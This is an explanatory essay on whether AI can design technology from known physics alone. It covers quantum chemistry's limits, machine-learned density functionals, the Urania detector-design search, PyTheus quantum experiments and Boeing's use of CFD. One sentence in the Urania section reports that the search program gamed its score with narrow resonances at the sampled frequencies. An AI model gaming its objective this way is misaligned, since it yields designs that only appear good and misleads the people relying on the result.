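# Can advanced AI invent new technology from known physics without new data?

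## Known laws, new data and the cost of calculation

By 1950, physicists knew the laws that govern ordinary matter, light and the flow of air and water, and those laws cover nearly everything engineers build. In principle, a designer can use them to calculate how a wing, a lens or a catalyst will behave before anyone makes one. Some forecasters therefore expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to produce decades of new technology in a few years, largely by calculation. Others expect AI to have to wait for experiments, as human researchers do.

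In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, expects the effect of a superior intelligence to fall between two extremes and to vary by field. He does not believe that it would solve every scientific and engineering problem within days, or that shortages of data and social friction would leave it with little to add. He thinks the most important discoveries in biology, chiefly new tools for measuring and altering cells, could come ten or more times as fast if there were many more talented researchers. By contrast, Melissa Du, a research engineer, argues in *The Scientist and the Simulator* that the physical world slows work on diseases and new materials more than any lack of reasoning does.

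Part of the disagreement comes from treating engineering and fundamental science as the same kind of work. Engineering means making a device or process that does a stated job, usually under known laws. Fundamental science means finding out which laws hold, or which unknown things exist. In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson quotes a similar distinction by his colleague Victor Weisskopf, who called the search for fundamental laws "intensive" research and the explanation of phenomena by known laws "extensive" research. Weisskopf classed high-energy physics as intensive, and solid-state physics and perhaps biology as extensive. Much extensive research is neither engineering nor fundamental science as defined here. For example, someone who explains why certain metals lose all electrical resistance has found no new law and built no device, though devices may follow.

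### Three needs behind the words "new data"

New data means any observation or measurement that nobody has made before the design work starts. The term groups together three needs that have little in common.

The most basic reason to collect new data is to find an unknown law. Particle physicists have too few measurements to choose between their theories, and a designer cannot rely on an equation that might be false.

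A designer who knows the law may still lack a measured input, a number or starting condition that the calculation needs and the law does not supply. The equations of elasticity hold for every steel beam, but the strength of a particular beam depends on the size and orientation of its crystal grains and on their defects, so someone has to examine the beam. IFP, a Washington think tank on science policy, identifies the link between this fine structure and a material's behaviour as the bottleneck for structural materials. Measured inputs can also enter a calculation meant to avoid them. In the 1910s the chemist W. C. McC. Lewis set out to calculate reaction rates from the independent properties of colliding molecules, but his predictions rested partly on measured rates. As Ruoff (2026) recounts in *What Rate Theories Compute*, the diameters of the molecules were poorly known, so Lewis adopted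 a common value and fitted it in two cases. For hydrogen iodide he took the critical energy from the way the measured rate changed with temperature.

The last step is the validation test, which checks whether the finished product behaves as calculated. Building the product may take longer than testing it. IFP says that synthesizing functional materials, which are used for their electronic or optical properties, can take years, because a laboratory often has to build new equipment to exacting tolerances and then search for the temperatures, pressures and concentrations that produce a good sample.

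Better calculation reduces some of these needs more than others. It cannot reveal an unknown law, though it can show which experiment would distinguish between two rival theories. It can replace some measured inputs, because quantum mechanics determines many molecular properties that chemists once had to measure. It can also reduce the number of validation tests by ruling out bad candidates beforehand, which saves a lot of time when each test takes months. How many tests remain depends on how much the builders trust the calculation.

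Old data that nobody has fully used are a separate source, and they are not new data by the definition above. IFP describes "stranded datasets", large collections that often cost millions of dollars to produce. Outsiders under-analyse them because the documentation is poor or the files are too big to handle. Amodei's favourite example is CRISPR, the gene-editing technique. Biologists had known since the 1980s that it was part of the bacterial immune system, but it took about 25 years for anyone to realise that it could be used for general gene editing. In Ruoff's example from chemistry, later information about the molecules reconciled older measurements of the chain reaction between hydrogen and oxygen.

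An AI that can read and remember all the relevant literature should do well with such material, but the material contains limited information. Ruoff re-ran an analysis of a well-studied enzyme, triosephosphate isomerase, using the same measurements and bounds but changing the prior assumption about which reaction rates were plausible. The median estimate for the energy of an intermediate state rose from 7.3 to 17.2 kilojoules per mole. A more intelligent analyst would still have to choose an assumption or get another measurement.

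### Why a known law is not yet a design

In April 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote, in a passage reproduced by the University of Rochester, that the laws behind "a large part of physics and the whole of chemistry" were completely known. For Dirac, the remaining difficulty was that applying these laws exactly leads to equations much too complicated to solve. He therefore wanted physicists to develop approximate methods that explain the main features of complex atoms without too much computation.

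Anderson replied 43 years later that calculation is only part of the difficulty. He accepted that all ordinary matter obeys simple electrodynamics and quantum theory, but denied that anyone can therefore reconstruct the world from those laws. New behaviour appears at each level of size and complexity, and people need new concepts to recognise it.

His simplest case is the ammonia molecule. Chemists draw it as a pyramid, with a nitrogen atom above a triangle of three hydrogens. The nitrogen passes through the triangle by quantum tunnelling and turns the pyramid inside out, some 30 billion times a second. The exact stationary state that the equations give is an equal mixture of the two pyramids and has the shape of neither. Anderson challenges his reader to predict the flipping from quantum mechanics without first thinking of the pyramid. The right intermediate picture is much harder to guess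 for larger systems. He says that physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some cold metals, 30 years before they explained it.

Optimists about AI can also cite this example, because if physicists lacked only an idea for those 30 years, a great deal of fast, good thinking might have found it much sooner. But Anderson's 30 years include whatever experiments physicists did in that time, and he does not separate the experiments from the thinking. His argument does rule out the possibility that more computing power alone would have been enough.

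Du makes a related point about compression, that a theory predicts well when a few numbers can stand in for very many details. Temperature and pressure, for example, are enough to describe a gas without following each of its 10²⁵ molecules. But in a human cell, which holds roughly ten billion protein molecules with at least 130,000 types of interaction between them, the identity of individual molecules matters. Biologists have found no similarly short list of quantities to describe a cell, and perhaps none exists.

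The difficulty Dirac described comes from how quickly an exact quantum description grows with the number of particles. If each particle has two possible states, up and down, two particles have four joint arrangements, three have eight, and N have 2ᴺ. A classical description lists the state of each particle, so it needs N entries. An exact quantum description needs a number for every joint arrangement, because the particles can be in all of them at once with different weights. For 50 particles that is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵ numbers, which fill 18 million gigabytes at 16 bytes each. Each further particle doubles the memory needed, so a computer with a thousand times the memory can handle only about ten more particles.

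Real electrons also have positions, which makes the calculation even harder. Walter Kohn (1999), in *Nobel Lecture*, called the resulting obstacle an "exponential wall". By his rough count, an accurate description of 100 interacting electrons needs about 10¹⁵⁰ adjustable numbers, while the accessible universe contains around 10⁸⁰ protons and neutrons. The exact approach works very well for a few electrons. In 1933 James and Coolidge calculated the energy that binds the hydrogen molecule, which has two electrons, using at most 13 adjustable numbers. They got 4.70 electronvolts, against a measured 4.75.

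According to Kohn, the wall blocks only the complete description. A designer usually wants just a few quantities, such as the total energy or where the electrons are densest, and Kohn noted that some hopelessly bad complete descriptions give very accurate values for these. It is difficult to know in advance which ones will.

### How accurate the calculations are

A simulation is a computer calculation of how a system behaves under given laws and inputs. If it starts from fundamental equations, and nobody has fitted it to measurements of the system in question, it is a first-principles calculation. How accurate it must be depends on the question, and chemical reactions are unforgiving. A reaction has to climb an energy barrier, and its rate follows the Arrhenius equation:

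k = A · exp(−E/RT)

Here k is the rate constant, E the activation energy (roughly the height of the barrier), T the absolute temperature, R the gas constant and A a factor that differs from reaction to reaction. If the calculated E is wrong by an amount d, the rate is wrong by a factor of exp(d/RT). At room temperature, 300 kelvin, RT is about 0.6 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), so an error of 1 kcal/mol changes the predicted rate about fivefold and an error of 3 kcal/mol changes it about 150-fold. A reaction predicted to finish in an hour might take five hours with the smaller error, or six days with the larger. Both errors are small compared with the energy of a chemical bond, which is about 110 kcal/mol in the hydrogen molecule. The effect on the rate is weaker at higher temperatures. At 700 kelvin, an error of 3 kcal/mol changes the rate about ninefold.

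Chemists mostly calculate the energies of molecules and solids with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate method based on quantum mechanics. It avoids Kohn's wall by working with the density of the electrons, a single number at each point of ordinary space. Kohn and Pierre Hohenberg showed in 1964 that this density determines the energy of the whole system in its lowest state. A program guesses a density, computes the average field acting on each electron, solves a simple equation for one electron at a time in that field, calculates a new density from the solutions, and repeats until the density stops changing. For the common versions, the amount of computation grows with the cube of the system's size, so a molecule twice as large takes eight times as much computation. According to Du, exact solutions reach tens of atoms, DFT reaches hundreds, and cruder "force fields", which leave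 out the electrons, reach millions.

DFT would be exact if anyone knew the true form of one term, the exchange-correlation functional, which turns the electron density into the energy from quantum interactions between electrons. Users instead choose among hundreds of approximations. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows how far these fall short of "chemical accuracy", the error of about 1 kcal/mol below which predictions become reliable for the laboratory. The table gives some of the paper's results on GMTKN55, a standard collection of 55 test sets for molecules made mostly of lighter elements. The overall score is a weighted average across the collection. The barrier column gives the error on one of the sets, and the last column converts that error into a rate with the formula above.

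| Functional | Type | Overall score (kcal/mol) | Mean error in barrier heights (kcal/mol) | Effect on a rate at 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| revPBE | semi-local | 8.35 | 7.84 | about 500,000-fold |
| r²SCAN | semi-local | 7.25 | 7.01 | about 130,000-fold |
| B3LYP | hybrid | 6.38 | 5.10 | about 5,000-fold |
| M06-2X | hybrid | 4.83 | 1.22 | about 8-fold |
| ωB97M-V | hybrid | 3.23 | 1.33 | about 9-fold |
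| Skala-1.1 | machine-learned | 2.80 | 1.75 | about 19-fold |

Semi-local functionals use only the density and a few related quantities at each point. Hybrids add an ingredient that links distant points, and their computation grows with the fourth power of system size. Skala, a neural network built by Luise and colleagues at Microsoft Research, learns those links but keeps the slower, cubic growth of semi-local functionals. It has the best overall score and comes first on 32 of the 55 sets, but the two best hybrids beat it on these barriers. The last column makes every functional look slightly worse than it may be in practice, because much of the error may cancel when a chemist compares two similar reactions.

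Skala's training set holds about 400,000 energy differences, most of which the Microsoft group computed with slow, near-exact quantum methods. The gain in accuracy therefore came mainly from known laws and a great deal of computing. It still depends indirectly on measurement, because earlier experiments had shown those methods to be accurate to about 1 kcal/mol.

Solids and surfaces are harder. Abdallah, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-learned exchange-correlation functionals for molecules, solids, and reactive surfaces*, point out that Skala does not yet handle periodic systems such as crystals, and that the choice between standard functionals can change the predicted rate of ammonia synthesis on a metal catalyst by up to a factor of 100. They trained their own functional, CIDER26SS, on calculated data for molecules and metal surfaces. They then tested it on a long-known failure of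 standard semi-local functionals, which place a carbon monoxide molecule in the hollows between the atoms of a platinum surface, while experiments find it on top of an atom. CIDER26SS predicted the right site even after the team had removed all bulk and surface data for platinum from its training. This is good evidence that the functional carries over to a metal left out of that data, although the team knew the answer beforehand.

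Other groups report progress with much less training data. Paul, Kanungo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-learned Laplacian-level density functional from exact exchange-correlation potentials and energies*, trained a functional on five atoms and three molecules and found it competitive with r²SCAN on reaction energies. As the table shows, r²SCAN is a modest target. Eberhard, Thiede and colleagues (2026), in *Derivative Informed Learning of Exchange-Correlation Functionals*, judge that machine-learned functionals still do not consistently outperform the traditional hybrids. Abdallah and colleagues write that few practitioners use them yet.

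An accurate barrier would still not be enough to calculate the rate, because the factor A in the rate formula depends on further physics. Some molecules cross the barrier and fall straight back, and others may leave faster than collisions can replace them. Ruoff examines a published calculation of hydrogen leaving a platinum surface, in which the researchers had adjusted the barrier to match measured rates. The adjustment brought the calculated rates closer to the measured ones, but the ratio between them then varied more with temperature, so fitting the barrier to measurements had hidden an error without correcting it.

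### Surrogate models and inverse design

Even a method with cubic scaling is too slow for testing millions of candidates. A surrogate model is a machine-learning model trained to reproduce the output of a slower simulation. IFP's examples include GNoME and MatterGen, which propose new materials and were trained on DFT data, though IFP also uses the term for models that learn from laboratory measurements. A surrogate trained only on a simulation's output is faster than the simulation but adds no new knowledge of nature. Luise and colleagues warn that models trained on DFT data inherit its errors. A surrogate can also add its own errors, especially for candidates unlike those in its training set.

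Speed matters most in inverse design. Ordinary simulation starts from a structure and computes its behaviour. In inverse design, the engineer defines a score for the desired behaviour, and a program proposes structures, simulates them, keeps or alters the ones that score well, and repeats the process. A device with 30 yes-or-no choices has about a billion variants. At one minute per simulation, simulating them all would take about 2,000 years. A surrogate that takes a millisecond per variant would finish in under two weeks, and a good search program tests only a small fraction of the variants.

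A search for the highest score finds good structures, but also structures that the simulation wrongly rates as good. The more candidates a program tries, the more likely it is to find such errors. Luise and colleagues say that computer screening for molecules and materials often passes too many candidates to the laboratory, where a large fraction fail. An AI that only searches faster would send more failures along with the successes, so how much validation remains depends on the simulation's accuracy.

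### What limits the returns to intelligence

Amodei borrows a question from economics and asks what an extra unit of intelligence is worth when other things are scarce. An air force with plenty of pilots and few planes, for example, gains nothing from another pilot. He lists five things that might limit the value of intelligence in this way, and calls the list a guess.

One limit is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, hardware takes time to build, and experiments often have to run in sequence because each depends on the last. This slows both the measurement of inputs and the validation tests, and it may set a minimum time for a large project however clever the planner is. Another limit is the need for data. More intelligence does not help where raw data are missing, and Amodei gives particle physics as an example.

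He uses "intrinsic complexity" to mean systems that are chaotic or otherwise unpredictable. Both calculation and measurement limit how well we can predict them. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties about the starting condition grow. If they grow tenfold every few days, measuring the starting condition ten times more accurately extends the forecast by only those few days, however well we understand the equations.

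Constraints from humans include laws, the rules for clinical trials and people's unwillingness to change their habits. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, though both work technically. The last constraint is physical law. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Amodei expects most of these limits to be severe at first and to ease later, as intelligence makes it possible to work around them. He treats only physical law as absolute. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what once required live animals, or build an instrument that collects the missing data. Such an instrument must itself be engineered, with inputs to measure and tests to pass, and the time this takes partly determines how long the other limits last.

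## Gravitational-wave detectors designed by a search program

Designing gravitational-wave detectors is about as close as any real project comes to inventing from known laws alone. Gravitational waves are ripples in space-time from events such as the collision of two black holes. Einstein predicted them in 1916, and the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO) first recorded one in 2015. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) describe a program called Urania that searches for better detectors. They calculate that dozens of its designs would be more sensitive than LIGO Voyager, a next-generation detector designed by human experts. Nobody appears to have built any of them yet.

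### How a detector senses a wave

A LIGO detector is L-shaped, with arms four kilometres long. Where the arms meet, a partly transparent mirror called a beam splitter sends half of a laser beam down each arm, and mirrors at the far ends reflect it back. The two beams overlap again at the beam splitter and almost cancel at the output. A passing gravitational wave lengthens one arm and shortens the other, so the beams return slightly out of step, which changes the light that reaches the photodetector.

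Physicists describe the size of a gravitational wave by its strain, which is the change in the difference between the two arm lengths, divided by the length of an arm. For a four-kilometre arm, a strain of 10⁻²¹ means a change of 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, about 1/400 of the width of a proton. Extra mirrors make such a small change easier to detect. An extra mirror in each arm sends the light through it about 300 times, which makes the arms behave as if they were about 1,200 kilometres long, according to Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, a web page by Adhikari's research group. Another mirror returns light that would otherwise escape towards the laser, and a mirror at the output adjusts which gravitational-wave frequencies the detector responds to best.

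Much of the remaining noise comes from the light itself. Photons arrive at random moments, so the measured brightness fluctuates. A stronger laser makes this "shot noise" smaller compared with the signal. But photons also push on the mirrors at random, and a stronger laser makes those pushes worse. In a simple interferometer the trade-off sets a floor called the standard quantum limit:

S ∝ ħ / (m ω² L²)

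Here S is the noise power, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, m is the mass of a mirror, ω is 2π times the frequency of the wave, and L is the arm length. Heavier mirrors and longer arms lower the floor. Some layouts get below it by making the two kinds of noise partly cancel. LIGO also uses "squeezed" light, which has less quantum uncertainty in one property and more in another. The other main sources of noise are ground movement, small variations in the laser's frequency and power, and heat, which makes the mirror coatings vibrate.

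### How Urania searches

Adhikari's group estimates that physicists have explored about ten fundamentally different detector layouts in 60 years. Krenn and colleagues estimate that ten mirrors and beam splitters allow more than 100 million. A program cannot easily search these through small improvements, because adding or removing a mirror is an abrupt change that small adjustments to the existing layout do not lead towards.

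The team got around this with one very general layout, a square grid of cells. Each cell has a beam splitter or a Faraday isolator (a device that routes light differently depending on its direction of travel) with four mirrors around it. Lasers or sources of squeezed light feed three sides of the grid, and the fourth side holds the readout. Making a mirror fully transparent effectively removes it, so the program can turn one layout smoothly into another by gradually changing the transparencies. One choice of settings gives the Voyager layout.

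A three-by-three grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers, and a five-by-five grid has 463. They include laser powers, the transparency and mass of each mirror, and the distances between components. The team set the same limits as for Voyager, such as a maximum path of four kilometres and a minimum light loss of five parts per million at each optical element. The team took the laser noise from measurements during LIGO's third observing run. The design therefore needed measured inputs, but they existed before the search began.

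Finesse, a simulator developed by the gravitational-wave community, calculates each candidate's noise and its response to a gravitational wave at 100 frequencies. Dividing the noise by the response gives the smallest strain the detector could sense at each frequency. Urania averages the logarithm of this figure across the target band and adds penalties if too much light passes through an optical element or reaches a photodetector. When the team used fewer frequencies, the program exploited this flaw in its score by finding designs with very narrow resonances exactly at those frequencies.

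Urania starts with a pool of thousands of mostly random designs and runs 1,000 optimisations at once. Each optimisation picks a design from the pool, with a preference for good ones, changes it slightly at random, and then follows the slope of the score until it stops improving. If the new design is better, it replaces the one it came from. The search went through long stretches of almost no gain, then improved suddenly when the program found a new strategy. It used about 1.5 million CPU-hours, equivalent to two months on 1,000 processor cores. According to *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's statement on the paper's publication in *Physical Review X* in 2025, developing and running the algorithms took roughly two years.

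### How much better the designs are

The team also compared its designs with versions of Voyager in which it had re-tuned more than 50 parameters for each frequency band, so that any remaining advantage had to come from the layout. The table gives the largest gain in sensitivity in each band.

| Target | Band (Hz) | Designs that beat re-tuned Voyager | Largest gain over re-tuned Voyager | Largest gain over original Voyager |
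|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many kinds of source | 20–5,000 | 7 | 4.2-fold | 6.8-fold |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 | 10 | 2.2-fold | 9.5-fold |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 | 3 | 4.0-fold | 5.0-fold |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 | 39 | 5.3-fold | 9.0-fold |

The paper gives the total as 50, but the counts for the four bands add up to 59. In the lowest band, much of the improvement over the original Voyager evidently came from re-tuning a human-designed layout for a narrower task.

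These are also peak gains. Averaged over the band, the best supernova design is only 1.6 times as sensitive as the re-tuned Voyager, and the best neutron-star design is 4.1 times as sensitive. Even so, a detector that can observe 4.1 times as far covers about 69 times the volume of space and should record about 69 times as many events. The group's web page gives a lower figure of about 50.

Adhikari makes a more modest claim about the existing observatory, LIGO. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, he says it would have been "something like 10 or 15%" more sensitive all along if its builders had known the program's ideas. This comparison differs from the one in the table and is probably a better guide to what a working observatory would have gained.

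### Making the designs readable

Adhikari called the first outputs "just a mess". To clean them up, the software sets each optical element to its most or least transparent value and checks the detector's sensitivity. If the sensitivity hardly changes, the software keeps the new setting, which removes the element or turns it into a plain mirror. It also deletes any space between elements that has no effect. This usually leaves only a few of the lasers and squeezed-light sources. The researchers simplified three designs further by hand, for example by replacing some short cavities with single mirrors, and then optimised them again. For the neutron-star design, they accepted half the sensitivity to get a simpler layout.

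Most of the designs the researchers examined feed laser light into the arms from the side instead of through a central beam splitter. The design for the widest band needs two 36-watt lasers, while Voyager needs one 152-watt laser. Keeping two lasers exactly synchronized may be difficult with current technology, so the researchers suggest splitting the beam of a single laser instead.

The same design adds a three-kilometre loop for the light between the arms and the readout. The researchers needed months to work out why this helped. Quanta Magazine reports that the program was probably using principles for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had identified decades earlier but nobody had pursued experimentally. Urania had no access to their papers and reached the idea by optimising the score. A well-read human or AI could in principle have found it in the literature.

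The supernova design has a better claim to be new. It contains a cavity with ten-gram mirrors, which the pressure of the light can move easily. In the simulation, this movement makes the signal about 1,000 times stronger and adds much less to the noise. Krenn and colleagues describe it as a generalisation of the "optical spring", the known effect of light pressure acting on a mirror like a spring. None of the designs relies on a new physical law, but the Max Planck statement says many of the program's tricks are still "completely alien" to the researchers.

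### What the simulation leaves out

The comparisons in the table include quantum noise and laser noise, but no noise from heat or ground movement. The team later calculated the thermal noise in its simplified designs and found far too much in those with short cavities. It raised the minimum cavity length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres, which lets the beam spread over more of each mirror, and ran the optimisation again. The design for the widest band still depends on progress in mirror coating materials to reduce noise and deliver its full gain at low frequencies, though other laboratories have demonstrated better coatings. The public collection also includes designs that beat Voyager when the score includes thermal and seismic noise.

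The simulation also assumes that every beam keeps one ideal shape, but real mirrors are slightly uneven and distort the light that strikes them. *A matter of perspective* (2025) includes a height map showing this unevenness on a current detector mirror, 30 centimetres across. Finesse can model distorted beams, but Urania's search did not use that feature. A designer can set a limit on the unevenness in advance, but the exact map is an input that can be measured only after the mirror is polished. The search also ignored how mirrors deform as they heat up, and the control systems that must hold the whole arrangement in position.

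The team tested how precisely a manufacturer would have to make the parts. It changed one parameter at a time by 1% or 0.1% and re-tuned whatever an operator could adjust, such as laser power. Most changes did little harm after re-tuning, though a few parameters need great care. The team then changed all the parameters at random, by between one part in 1,000 and one part in 100,000. Sensitivity fell, but the team did not consider the loss unreasonable. This is reassuring about errors of these sizes, but the tests could not reveal effects missing from the simulator.

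A validation test would settle more. The group writes on its undated web page, "No discovered topology has been built", and proposes a small prototype in a laboratory at Caltech. A full-size test would take far longer. Construction of LIGO began in 1994, and it made its first detection 21 years later, after a four-year shutdown for improvements. Most of the new designs could use the existing sites without extreme changes, which should save some of that time.

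### Faster searches since 2025

Follow-up work has mostly made the search faster. Finesse cannot directly calculate how the score changes with each parameter, so an optimiser has to run it many times to work this out. Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, trained a surrogate model on a million random designs. Over five rounds, they used it to find better designs, checked those with Finesse, and added the results to the training data. For a three-by-three grid with 169 parameters, they reached a target sensitivity in under three and a half hours, compared with 32 hours using Finesse alone. On the smallest grid the two times were 54 and 70 minutes, so the advantage grows with problem size. Even the first version of the surrogate, trained only on poor random designs, led to designs much better than any in its training data.

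Another approach is to rewrite the simulator so that it calculates the slope. Klimesch and Krenn present one such simulator, Differometor, in *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*. EuroHPC JU's *De-Novo Design of Gravitational Wave Detectors with Artificial Intelligence* records an award of 90,000 node-hours on a European supercomputer for a new search with Differometor, from October 2025 to April 2026, but gives no results. *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026) combines this kind of simulation with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, because some choices, such as a component's material, do not vary smoothly.

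In *ADAPT for Science*, Feng, Ni and colleagues (2026) used language models, including GPT-6 Astra, to rewrite the search procedure itself. On eight layouts new to the system, the average final score was 0.204, compared with 0.452 for the best standard optimiser (lower is better). Most of the benefit came from choosing a good starting point from a library of 15,409 earlier designs. Adam, a standard optimiser, scored 0.776 on its own and 0.256 from the starting points the system had chosen. All the results are from simulation, and Feng and colleagues leave real measurements to future work.

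### An entanglement experiment that worked

Krenn began with tabletop experiments in quantum optics, where a laboratory can test a design much sooner. Puiu (2024) recounts in *Can AI Discover New Physics?* that Krenn's early program MELVIN took a few hours to find an experiment that he and his colleagues had failed to find in many weeks. The physicists built it and observed the type of entanglement they wanted. Entangled photons share a single quantum state, so measurements on them are linked even when the photons are far apart.

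*Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* (Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and Krenn, 2022) introduced a more general program. PyTheus represents an experiment as a graph, a set of points joined by lines. The graph shows the components, the paths of photons and whether photons have interacted. PyTheus starts with a graph that covers all possible experiments of a given size, then adjusts it until the calculated output matches the quantum state the user asked for.

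One of its designs is for entanglement swapping. In the early 1990s Anton Zeilinger and colleagues proposed starting with two entangled pairs of photons, A with B and C with D. If an experimenter brings B and C together and detects them in the right way, A and D become entangled even though they have never interacted. When Sören Arlt, Krenn's student, used the program to look for the best way to do this, it returned a simpler arrangement that looked nothing like Zeilinger's and drew on a separate field, multiphoton interference. Krenn was convinced it was wrong until a separate mathematical analysis showed that it should work. In December 2024 Xiao-Song Ma's team at Nanjing University reported building it. Quanta Magazine says the experiment worked as intended but gives no measured values.

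This is better evidence than the detector designs offer, because the prediction came first and a separate laboratory tested it. Laboratories have also carried out numerous experiments designed by the group's programs, according to Krenn and Champion's *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (2026). But people did much of the work. They chose the problem, the components and the scoring method, and they had to work out why the answer was right. In *Terry vs an AI, Round 1* (2023), a specialist who tried to rediscover one PyTheus design by hand suspects that the program relies on the ingenuity of its human collaborators "far more than he lets on".

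### Why optics is easy to search

Krenn and colleagues expect their method to work wherever there is an enormous number of possible designs, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a well-defined objective. Many fields have the first. Optics is unusual in how well it meets the second, because the equations for each component are simple. A beam splitter with incoming light fields a₁ and a₂ produces outgoing fields

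b₁ = r·a₁ + i·t·a₂ and b₂ = i·t·a₁ + r·a₂

where r and t give the reflected and transmitted shares of the field, r² + t² = 1 if no light is lost, and i marks a shift of a quarter of a wave. The simulator links such equations for all the components and solves them together. Light beams in empty space pass through each other without interacting, so for a detector the number of equations grows roughly in line with the number of components. The exponential wall that Kohn described for electrons does not arise. Finesse can calculate shifts as small as 10⁻¹³ of a wave's phase in an instrument several kilometres long, whereas a chemist using DFT may not know a reaction rate to within a factor of ten.

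A detector also needs only a few types of component, and engineers have already measured how real ones behave. Urania mostly rearranges mirrors, beam splitters and lasers, whereas a catalyst designer may have to consider a new material with unknown properties for every candidate. Testing a candidate in simulation takes very little computing time. In the 32-hour run with Finesse alone, Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues made 25.6 million simulator calls, or about 220 a second.

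The objective is also unusually simple, since a single curve of noise against frequency captures most of what astronomers want from a detector. But Urania's score leaves out construction cost and the difficulty of keeping the mirrors aligned, so the highest-scoring design may not be the best one to build.

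## How far computation has replaced the wind tunnel

Engineers have had the equations of air flow since the 1840s, when George Stokes completed work that Claude-Louis Navier had begun in 1822. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's laws of motion to a fluid and include its viscosity, or internal friction. They describe nearly all air flow around an airliner, yet aircraft companies still spend thousands of hours testing models in wind tunnels.

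Every part of an air flow pushes on the parts around it, whereas the light beams in a gravitational-wave detector cross without affecting each other. Small disturbances in the air grow until the flow becomes turbulent, with eddies of many sizes. A designer's main problem is how much computation it takes to solve the equations of air flow, though mathematicians still study whether the solutions always stay smooth.

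### Why turbulence is costly

The cost depends on the Reynolds number, which compares the momentum of a flow with its internal friction:

Re = ρUL/μ

Here ρ is the density of the air, U its speed, L the size of the object and μ the viscosity. Large eddies break up into smaller ones until they are small enough for friction to smooth them out. The higher the Reynolds number, the smaller the smallest eddies are. In the standard theory of turbulence, the largest eddies are about Re^(3/4) times as wide as the smallest. A grid fine enough to capture the smallest needs that many points in each of three directions, or about Re^(9/4) in total. A finer grid also needs shorter time steps, because the air should not cross more than about one cell per step. The number of steps therefore also grows as Re^(3/4), and the total work grows as Re³.

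Take a wing seven metres from front to back, flying at 85% of the speed of sound at 35,000 feet. The air passes at about 252 metres per second, and its viscosity divided by its density is about 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ square metres per second. This gives:

- a Reynolds number of about 46 million
- smallest eddies about 12 micrometres across
- about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ grid points
- about 10²³ updates of a grid point while the air passes over the wing once

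Storing five numbers per grid point would take around a thousand times the memory of the largest supercomputers. If each update takes 1,000 arithmetic operations, a computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second would need about three years to run the simulation. These figures are rough, since turbulence fills only a thin layer along the wing and the wake behind it, and the grid can be coarser elsewhere. But the simulation covers only one wing shape at one speed and angle, and a designer needs thousands of these.

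The obstacle to simulating airflow in full is less severe than the one in quantum chemistry, where the memory needed for an exact description grows exponentially with the number of particles. A thousand times the memory adds only about ten particles, whereas a computer a thousand times as powerful could handle a Reynolds number ten times as high. Faster computers may eventually make the full calculation possible for a wing.

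### What engineers calculate instead

Until then, engineers use simpler equations. Simulating flow on a computer is called computational fluid dynamics (CFD). *Effectiveness of CFD for Aircraft Design* (Raj, 2024) sorts the common methods into four levels. The simplest, which entered design work in the 1960s, ignores friction and treats the flow as smooth. It needs only a grid on the aircraft's surface and runs in seconds or minutes. Methods from the 1970s added shock waves, the abrupt jumps in pressure that form where air moves faster than sound. In the 1980s engineers began to use the Euler equations, which leave out only friction and related effects. These can model the vortices that come off a fighter's wing but not the total drag, because some of it comes from friction.

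Since the 1990s most designers have used the Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes (RANS) equations, which describe the average flow rather than each eddy. The eddies still carry momentum from one layer of air to another, and the averaged equations contain terms for this transfer but do not provide enough information to calculate them. A "turbulence model" estimates these terms from the average flow. The widely used Spalart–Allmaras model adds one more equation, whose constants come from experiments on simple flows such as wakes and the layer of slow air along a flat plate. A RANS calculation therefore depends on measurements, though not necessarily of the aircraft under design. Other methods compute the large eddies directly and model only the small ones. Raj says that these methods represent the physics better but are not yet widely used.

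Boeing engineers also adjusted their calculations to the company's own tests by adding a single fixed correction to all the drag values from a program. They then checked whether the program predicted the differences between designs and flight conditions. A designer choosing between two wings can work with an error that is the same for both. *Validation and Minimizing CFD Uncertainty for Commercial Aircraft Applications* (Tinoco, 2009) shows that two Boeing programs predicted different levels of drag but the same change from one configuration to another.

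### Boeing's count of wings

Tinoco, who worked at Boeing, also charts how many wings the company tested in wind tunnels for successive airliners. The number fell from 77 around 1980, at the time of the 757 and 767, to 38, 18 and then 11, and stayed at 11 for the 787. *Contributions of CFD to the 787* (Ball, 2008) has the same chart and adds the number of CFD runs, which rose to 60 times its original level.

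Boeing has given other figures for the older aircraft. A manager quoted by Boeing (2003) said the 767 involved more than 50 wing configurations and expected no more than a dozen for the 7E7, which became the 787. Boeing (2004) gave a past maximum of 60. The reduction is therefore about fourfold to sevenfold, depending on the starting figure. Tinoco claims a smaller reduction in the testing itself, with 50% less tunnel work on the aircraft's outer shape.

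Computation was probably a major cause. In the 1980s Boeing could no longer reach its drag targets by designing wings through trial and error. For the 777 and the later 737s, its engineers used a form of inverse design, in which they chose the pressure they wanted at each point on the wing and a program found a matching shape. This method fell short on a four-engine aircraft in the 1990s, so they began to use programs that changed the shape to reduce drag directly. They used these programs on the 787.

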